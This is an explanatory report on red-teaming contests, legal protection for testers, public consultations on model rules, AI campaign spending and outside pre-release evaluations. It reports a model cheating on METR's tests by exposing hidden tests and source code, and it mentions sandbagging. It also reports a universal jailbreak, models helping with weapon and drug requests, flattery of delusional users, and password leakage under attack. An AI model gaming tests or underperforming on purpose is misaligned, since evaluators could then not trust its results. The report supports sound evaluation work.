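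An earlier Gray Swan contest, in March and April 2025, was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which over 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) put the prize money at $171,800. The company offered $300,000 for the contest it relaunched in October 2026, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

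### What a quiet exercise is worth

A single successful attack refutes the claim that a model never does something, no matter who found the attack or who paid them. The attack should be reproducible, because the same prompt can produce different results, as IMDA observed in Singapore. A successful attack does not show how often the failure will happen in ordinary use. The attackers in the 2026 contest could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to provoke. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the contest's success rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

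An exercise that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. Suppose that each attempt has the same probability p of success and that attempts are independent. The probability that n attempts all fail is

P(no success) = (1 − p)^n

If the success rate per attempt, p, is 0.5%, the average for Claude Opus 4.5, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail. A company that announces 100 failed attacks has therefore shown very little. The highest p that is still plausible after n failures and no successes is roughly 3/n, which comes from setting the probability of n straight failures to 5% and solving for p. Ruling out a success rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence therefore takes about 600 failed attempts. The 580 failures at DEF CON come close to that number, but they cover only one trick and the mixture of models tested there.

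Real attempts are not independent or equally likely to succeed. A few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes in the 2026 contest, so 600 failures by beginners are weak evidence of what an expert could do. Persistence also matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that a single query produced violations for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, and that ten queries raised the figure to nearly 100% for most models.

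The rule for stopping can also make a bad result look good. Suppose a developer tests in rounds of 100 attempts and stops after the first round with no successes. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the developer fixes nothing, it will get a clean round within three rounds 94% of the time. A reader who hears only about the last round will think the model improved. To judge an exercise that found few or no successful attacks, readers need to know how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were, what access they had and why they stopped. Dziemian and colleagues published the running count of successes for each model. It rose in a roughly straight line, which suggests that the participants had not run out of working attacks when the contest ended.

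### Security theatre

Companies had rarely disclosed this much when Feffer and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024. The researchers warned that presenting red teaming as the answer to every risk verged on "security theater", meaning precautions that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

A review of 104 research papers and six real exercises found no agreement on what red teaming was, who should do it or what counted as success. Each of the six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three published specific examples of what went wrong, and none disclosed its full cost. It was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. A company could therefore cite red teaming as a stamp of approval, and regulators could accept it without learning what the testers had found.

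The paper makes a strong case against vague announcements about red teaming but a weaker one against red teaming itself. Its six exercises came from public reports, which might never mention a model that a red team had stopped. That none of the six blocked a release is therefore weak evidence of how often red teaming does so. The paper also acknowledges that companies may do good work in private, and that in every case red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises testers for concentrating on technical flaws in models and argues that red teaming is only a small part of the tools needed.

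Standard reporting, which Feffer and colleagues themselves proposed, would answer much of this criticism. At a minimum, they wanted each report to state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings and what other tests the model had undergone. Goals set beforehand matter most, because they allow an exercise to fail. The minimum omits access and the stopping rule, although the longer list of questions covers access and time limits. A company could also run five exercises and report only the one with the mildest findings, so it should say how many it ran.

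At DEF CON in 2024, organisers published documentation that made claims about OLMo, an openly available language model, and asked people to prove the claims wrong. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), a "flaw report" had to describe unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. In two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prizes. The organisers had deliberately made the claims impossible to meet, so the result is not a fair basis for judging OLMo. It does show that a crowd can test written claims, and that readers can learn from each accepted report which claim was false.

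### Legal protection for independent testers

Independent researchers can choose their own targets and publish without a developer's approval, but the developer may object. Feffer and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. The researchers told OpenAI and published their findings 90 days later. OpenAI reduced the problem only after publication, and it also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks.

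Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of this research. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public interest research. They reported that fear of losing access led some people to study milder problems or share findings only with close contacts. The evidence came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and it did not cover people who were too afraid to start such research. If the paper is right, published failures could be scarce because testers are cautious rather than because the models are safe.

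They asked companies for two promises. The first was a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Such rules typically require researchers to keep details confidential for about 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. The second was a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, either by having a trusted body such as a university approve the work or by offering an independent appeal.

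One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The legal promise largely avoids this problem because it protects only people who can later show they followed the rules, and offers no defence against criminal charges. Protecting researchers' accounts is harder because the company has to distinguish researchers from attackers while they are still working. Longpre and colleagues would leave that decision to outside institutions, but they admit companies might pick only a few partners and exclude critics.

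Before the paper came out, OpenAI read a draft and extended its safe harbour from traditional security work to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the limits unclear. OpenAI's safety bounty of 2026 added payment for outside testers. It mainly covers listed problems, but OpenAI may also reward other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy. Researchers who want to test for biological risks can apply to OpenAI's private campaigns when it runs them. The protection that Longpre and colleagues proposed would instead cover research into any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids.

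## Asking the public what it wants, 2023 to 2026

Before testers can show that a model misbehaves, somebody has to decide what counts as misbehaviour. AI companies had mostly decided this themselves, but from 2023 some began to ask the public.

Companies describe three different activities as public engagement. They measure opinion, which commits them to nothing. They let people's answers change a decision, such as which rules a model should follow. And they try to change people's minds, through advertising or by paying to elect politicians who share their views. To tell whether a consultation gave people any influence, an outsider can ask whether the company would have acted differently if the public had answered differently.

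### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trained its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic compiled its own list from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, trained a second model on a list drawn from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

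A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but its tools could not match by race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, which is debatable because only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT in March 2023.

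Participants used a platform called Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own statements. The researchers started with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything.

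To choose among the 275, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the voters into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. With two groups, the score of a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

where each term is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. Suppose that 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with something. Group A had 708 members and group B had 386, so the statement would win an ordinary vote with about 76%. (The groups add up to 1,094 people, more than the stated sample.) Its score, however, is only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, and the lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723.

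*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because a statement could pass only if at least 72% of each group agreed with it. But it protects only minorities large and distinct enough for the software to identify as a group. If a minority of 100 people within group A all rejected a statement, but everyone else in group A and 95% of group B supported it, the statement would still score 0.82 and pass.

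The researchers set the threshold so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as training instructions, changing "AI should be respectful", for example, to "Choose the response that is most respectful". They did not ask participants how to resolve conflicts between principles, and left that to the model.

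The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so they could attribute any difference to the principles.

The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful. On harm, the models differed by 22 points on the Elo rating scale, which means people would prefer one of them about 53% of the time. The paper's text suggests that the standard model did slightly better, but its table labels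 the score the other way round.

On questions from opinion surveys, the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans, whatever their politics. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined to give opinions more often, which fits the public's request for impartiality. People may not want a chatbot to express their views, so a model that follows the public's instructions can give answers that are less representative of the public.

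The models also differed in conversation. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The researchers chose prompts likely to reveal such differences, so these examples don't show how often the models differ. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The experiment is therefore good evidence that public input changed a model, but weaker evidence that the model did what the public asked.

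### OpenAI's grants

In May 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in setting rules for AI democratically. The announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and of decisions to deploy them. But the grants covered only how models should behave, such as when a chatbot may give medical advice, and OpenAI did not intend the results to bind it, at least at first. The announcement listed "participation washing", roughly consulting people for the sake of appearances, among the things that can undermine a democratic process.

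Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries sought grants from OpenAI's democratic inputs program, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose ten teams. Each team had to involve at least 500 people. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), one team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that had over 72% support among Democrats, Independents and Republicans alike. In every session, the same team found a small group who thought it wrong to restrict a chatbot's answers at all and strongly disagreed with the majority's choice.

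Two other findings limit what companies can conclude from consulting the public. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how models behaved. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a company that consults people once can't claim their agreement for long. OpenAI responded to the results by forming a team to build public input into its models.

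### The Model Spec

In 2025 OpenAI asked people for views that could change the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States and all able to read English. Each person read 5 to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, but didn't review the Spec itself.

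OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec because OpenAI chose the requests and, as it acknowledged, the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The model might therefore agree with people even where the Spec gives little guidance.

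Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal review decided which to accept. Two outside summaries, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), give the same examples:

| Suggestion | OpenAI's decision |
| --- | --- |
| Make clear that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted |
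| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred, pending more research and product work |

OpenAI had some good reasons to keep a veto. Participants judged answers in isolation, so they could support erotica without having to consider how to keep it from children. But OpenAI did not ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

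The decision on erotica also shows how hard it is to trace a consultation's influence. According to OwnYourAI, public support for allowing it matched what OpenAI already intended. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the participants' answers made any difference. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that by October 2025 OpenAI had said it would allow erotic content, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was defending the decision by saying the company was "not the elected moral police of the world".

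When a developer adopts a suggestion from the public, at first only a document changes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training may lag behind the text and that models do not yet fully follow it. The company credits public feedback with many changes to the Spec since its first version in 2024, but staff from across OpenAI approve the final wording.

### Influence without power

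Critics of such projects can argue that they give a company legitimacy while the company keeps all the power. OpenAI gave this argument some support by listing greater legitimacy as a key goal of its 2025 study. Supporters can reply that people's answers had real effects, since Anthropic's experiment produced a measurably different model and OpenAI rewrote part of its rules.

Both points are right, but the consultations had little effect. Anthropic's participants shaped a research model, and the process did not oblige the company to use their principles in its products. OpenAI's participants could propose changes to the Spec only indirectly, and the company was less likely to accept changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec. Neither company asked people how much risk to accept or when to hold back a release. Someone who distrusts a developer because it might rush out a dangerous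 model would have little reason to trust it more after being consulted about a chatbot's tone.

A company could give people more power while keeping its veto by promising in advance to adopt any suggestion that passed a set threshold or explain publicly why it refused. OpenAI explained some of its refusals and released the participants' responses. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) added about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers, which participants had written or rated. Outsiders can use this material to compare what the participants wanted with what OpenAI's models do, although they still can't see the internal review.

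None of these projects reported whether taking part changed people's trust in the company. Huang and colleagues measured the models, not changes in participants' trust. The closest result comes from OpenAI's grants, where two teams found that people who had taken part in a discussion were more likely to think the public was capable of helping to guide AI. But confidence in the public could rise even as trust in OpenAI fell. Even if taking part did increase trust in the company, it would do so for only about a thousand people, and everyone else would have only the company's word that it had listened.

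### Anthropic's survey of Americans

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of a survey series called the Anthropic Public Record. The polling firm YouGov had surveyed 51,993 members of its online panel, aged 16 and over, between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, below state and local government (19%), the federal government (20%), international bodies (20%) and independent experts (43%).

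The 15% figure comes from a question about who should make decisions. A person could believe everything an AI company says about its products and still not want it to decide how society uses AI. The other 85% did not all express distrust, because the total includes people who skipped the question or answered "don't know". The figure is for AI companies in general, not Anthropic specifically.

Respondents also chose up to three answers to a question about what should happen to ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest. Legal liability for harm came first with 47%, followed by putting safety ahead of growth (44%), independent watchdogs with real power (29%) and slowing development for safety (27%). People evidently wanted companies to face consequences, but the survey did not measure whether liability would make them trust the companies.

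Anthropic's evidence of public distrust in AI companies, itself included, is more believable than a good result would have been, because the company has an interest in good news. Anthropic also disclosed its sample, dates and weighting. But the bad results applied to the whole industry, and many of them suited Anthropic's political position. The company favours stricter regulation than many of its competitors do, and it presented the results alongside its own proposals for mandatory independent testing and government power to block dangerous releases. Its summary of those proposals did not mention liability, the safeguard respondents chose most often.

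Publishing the survey is therefore some evidence that Anthropic is open about public opinion, but not that its models are safe. Later surveys will be a better test of that openness, because Anthropic has promised to repeat the survey regularly and readers will notice if it drops the question on trust after a worse result. In the meantime, national polls by other organisations provide a check.

### Campaign money

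Companies and their executives spent far more on persuasion than the $1 million OpenAI had spent on its grants. Much of the money went through super PACs, American political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. The two main networks had opposing goals for the 2026 midterm elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aim | Light national rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to pass their own |
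| Main known backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The sums raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, which reported before the vote that half of Public First's money came from Anthropic. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which relied on Public First's own count of its spending. The results are weak evidence about persuasion because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Meta also had a super PAC, set up partly to counter state regulation, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate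 ads* (2025).

The companies' responsibility for this spending varies. Anthropic gave money itself. On the other side, the Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, which OpenAI's head of global policy reportedly helped to conceive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). The companies have stressed that the groups are independent of them. Some donors can't be identified. The Los Angeles Times article found that millions of dollars on Anthropic's side came from undisclosed sources, and *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) noted that a nonprofit arm of Leading the Future could run advertisements on political issues without naming its donors.

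The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI safety law and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC, reported $8.3 million in spending against him and about $15 million in spending for him by an Anthropic-backed group. Bores lost 39% to 35% in June, the month Anthropic published its survey.

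Many of the advertisements made no argument about AI. One praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies, and another told voters in Utah that President Trump approved of their representative. An advertisement for a Texas candidate mentioned only "promoting American technology investment". Voters who saw these advertisements might never have learned that they were paid for because of AI. Such advertisements can help elect politicians who favour a network's policies, and can warn others of what might happen if they oppose them, without persuading any voter to trust an AI company.

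## Outside tests of models before release, 2024 to mid-2026

Outside evaluators can give the public evidence about whether a particular new model is safe, which public consultations and campaign advertisements do not. Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI and other frontier developers have let a few outside evaluators test models before release. The tests have become more thorough, but developers still choose most of the testers and decide how much the testers see. OpenAI's contracts also let it decide much of what its testers publish.

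The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) mainly tests how much models can do without human help. Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who are supposed to control it. Government institutes in Britain and the United States focus on national security risks, including whether a model could help someone break into computers or build a biological weapon.

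### How a test proceeds

In June 2026 METR (2026) published a candid account of its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI gave it access to the final model and a "railfree" version. Testers often ask for versions with fewer safeguards because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. METR could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI also updated its answers to METR's risk questionnaire.

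METR used the model through an API, sending requests to OpenAI's computers and getting answers back. This is close to black-box testing, in which testers see a model's inputs and outputs but can't examine its weights or retrain it. Testers with such limited access can miss a good deal. When METR's staff tested GPT-4, as part of the Alignment Research Center, they could not retrain it and never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that reliably judging the model's risky abilities would require both retraining it and testing the released version.

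Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability. How well it performs depends partly on its harness (the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and retry failed steps) and on its budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test in which Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget, so stopping at 10 million tokens would have greatly understated the model's ability.

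Scoring also takes judgement. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted such attempts:

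| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR regarded none of these figures as robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This inference is reasonable, but it relies partly on OpenAI's own figures.

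Evaluators may also have little time. METR sent OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, days before the launch, so OpenAI could not take longer to act on it unless it was willing to postpone the release.

### Who decides what the public reads

Before METR could publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look for confidential information and not judge its conclusions. METR changed no conclusions because of the review, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" on which the public could rely.

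METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 needed OpenAI's approval, and METR noted in it that no other report on its website had needed a developer's approval. Its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol carried the same notice. Lucas Sato, who worked on the GPT-5 report, said METR had redacted details of an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about the interim report. He added that the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone.

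METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to the checklist had made it more confident that the measurements were not misleading. Readers could not see all the information that had reassured METR.

OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with evaluators in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators must get written approval before publishing their work. The contracts count the output of unreleased models and the contract terms themselves as confidential. Once a model is public, evaluators may publish results they get from the public version. OpenAI says it reviews publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. This is a wider power than the one METR described, because a company and its evaluator can easily disagree about whether an unwelcome finding is accurate.

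OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but an evaluator still needs OpenAI's invitation to test the next model.

These warnings make METR's reports more credible, because an organisation trying to please OpenAI would probably leave them out. But the public sees only the reports that developers approve. If OpenAI blocked a report, METR might not be free to explain why, so the absence of a damning report is weak evidence that METR found no serious problems.

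METR has tried to correct the impression that it would warn the public. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* (2024) explains that METR had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and that its work on them had been informal pilots or research. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect a release. Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff may comment on a laboratory only if public information supports what they say. For example, they may point out that a company's safety framework lacks a certain element, but they should avoid sweeping remarks about which laboratory is ahead.

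### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, names training data and model weights as intellectual property that needs protection. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a detailed account of those safeguards could show criminals how to get past them. The Forum therefore wants assessors to prove that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any, and then to receive only what they need. It also reports that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

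METR considers it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets, and developers might share less if they couldn't. These reasons justify removing specific secrets from a report, but they don't justify blocking its conclusion about risk. A contract could limit the developer to redacting listed kinds of information, require the evaluator to mark each redaction, and guarantee that the overall conclusion appears.

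The Forum's standards for a good assessment cover rigour, expertise, access and security, but not a right to publish. The Forum also allows a developer's own staff to carry out some "open-ended" assessments, provided they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original testing. These staff may find real faults, but outsiders have no more reason to trust them than to trust the rest of the company.

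### Testing by governments

Governments can test for dangers that private evaluators know little about, because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret. They also don't depend on developers for money. In August 2024, agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

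The Trump administration renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allowed tests in classified environments.

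CAISI could now test models from five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had renegotiated their agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted the five as all the major American laboratories. Participation remained voluntary, and no law guaranteed CAISI's existence. CAISI was also exposed to politics. Its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. He had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration, and The Washington Post reported that White House officials had been concerned about his ties to the company, although he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. A government evaluator that doesn't depend on developers' money can therefore still have reasons to be harsh on one company or lenient with another.

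Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute. Its chief responsible AI officer called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence in advanced AI systems", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. But the American agreements serve mainly to inform the government and help companies improve their products. NIST did not say in its announcement how many of CAISI's 40 evaluations had found a serious problem, so the total does not show whether the models were safe.

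The American government became more secretive that summer. On 3 August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). There may be good reasons to hide the test questions, but people can't judge what a pass means if they don't know what the test measures.

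Governments can publish test results that reflect badly on a developer, as the British institute did with GPT-5.5. Its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a single method of attack that got forbidden hacking advice from the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, to build software that applied the method automatically. OpenAI repeats the finding in its 2026 guide, which suggests that it does not use outside tests purely as reassurance.

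### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with their own internal safety tests. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters around its models so that the other could test the models themselves. They published the results on 27 August in two reports, one by OpenAI (2025) and the other, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, by Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025). All the models were already public, so no release depended on the results.

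| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models under test | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini |
| Subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming | Flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, help with misuse, evading oversight |
| Better results | Claude was best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them | o3 often matched or beat Anthropic's own models |
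| Worse results | Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests |

In OpenAI's test for false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful. o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong. In one attack, Claude Opus 4 revealed a password even after recognising the attempt to steal it and reasoning that it should not reveal it.

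Anthropic used a version of Claude to play the user in about 1,000 simulated conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. Another Claude model scored them, usually without being told which model it was judging. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with requests about drugs, bombs and terrorist attacks, often when the simulated user simply asked. Every model except o3 had some problem with flattery, and some eventually encouraged users who appeared to have delusions. Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned". In their summary, they describe o4-mini as at least as well behaved overall as Anthropic's models, but in their detailed results it was among the models that did worse at resisting misuse.

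Neither company claimed that the comparisons were exact, and some of the differences between their models came from the tests. OpenAI's tests of conflicting instructions replayed attacks that its red teams had devised against its own models, which made the tests easier for Claude. Similarly, Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults. But Anthropic also ran many tests through a text-only system designed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with their tools in about 6% of conversations.

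A rival can be a good tester because it has expertise and computing power that few outside evaluators can match, and it gains if customers learn of its competitor's faults. But OpenAI and Anthropic each knew that the other was about to publish a report on their models, which could encourage both to be gentle. Both also stood to benefit if the public believed that leading models were basically sound, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. An evaluator that sells no models and has none being tested doesn't face these pressures.

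Both companies published serious faults in the other's models, and each admitted that its rival did better on some tests, so the exercise doesn't look like an agreement to praise each other. Its weakness is that either company can decline to repeat it. Bowman and colleagues expect such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take so much organisation, and suggest that developers publish their tests so that anyone can use them.

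### Matching the claim to the evidence

Outside testing can mean very different kinds of work, which the Frontier Model Forum divides by purpose. In *confirmation*, outsiders check the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the methods and reasoning. In *robustness* work, they test the developer's claims with their own methods, including attacks. In *supplementation*, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff. A biologist who helps a company design a better test may make the model safer without verifying any claim about it.

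OpenAI's account of November 2025 also describes three forms of outside assessment: independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and "probing", in which specialists try a model on tasks from their own work. It gives a good example of a review from the preparation of gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download. OpenAI needed to know whether criminals could retrain the models for biological or computer attacks, so it tried the retraining itself. It asked outside assessors to examine the results, since few organisations could repeat such a large experiment. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the others. This let readers see what difference the assessors had made, although the assessors still depended on OpenAI to run the experiment.

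The guide that OpenAI published in May 2026 matches each kind of claim to a suitable test:

| Claim | Suitable test | What the evaluator should report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How capable a model is at a certain task | The strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build | The tools, budget and cost, and why the setup represents such a user |
| One model outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both, with a shared or standard harness | The shared setup and its known limitations |
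| The safeguards withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The safeguards, the method of attack and the effort allowed |

A test that suits one claim can mislead about another. Testing every model with the same simple harness allows a fair comparison, but it can understate what each model could do with better tools. A company shouldn't use a low score from such a test to claim that its model lacks a dangerous ability.

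The guide also lists faults that evaluators should look for. A model may cheat, refuse the task or have seen the answers in training, and the task itself may be impossible or badly scored. For example, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating. A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

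Following this advice would make outside tests much easier to interpret. But the guide comes from a company whose models the evaluators test, and it makes disclosure subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". It also does not settle how outsiders should test what a model is inclined to do, as opposed to what it is able to do, when the concern is misbehavior.

### What 300 clean runs show

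Suppose an outside evaluator runs a model 300 times and it never does the forbidden thing. The formula for failed attacks in red teaming gives the highest failure rate, p, that is still plausible at the 95% level:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence that the model fails less than about 1% of the time. But a 1% failure rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. Even a model that fails once in a thousand runs has a 74% chance of passing all 300. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million runs without a failure.

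Whether a 1% failure rate is low enough depends on the failure. Most people could accept a chatbot that gets the date wrong in one of every hundred conversations, but not one that helps someone build a weapon that often.

The calculation also assumes the runs are independent. If the evaluator asked 30 questions ten times each, and the model always treated the same question the same way, the 300 runs would count as only 30 independent runs, and the upper bound would be 9.5%.

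The test must also resemble real use. An evaluator who asks short, polite questions learns little about how a model behaves in a conversation that lasts for hours, or when an attacker has already found a weak point. Repeating the same questions won't solve this, because it only measures the model's answers to them more precisely.

### Models that recognise a test

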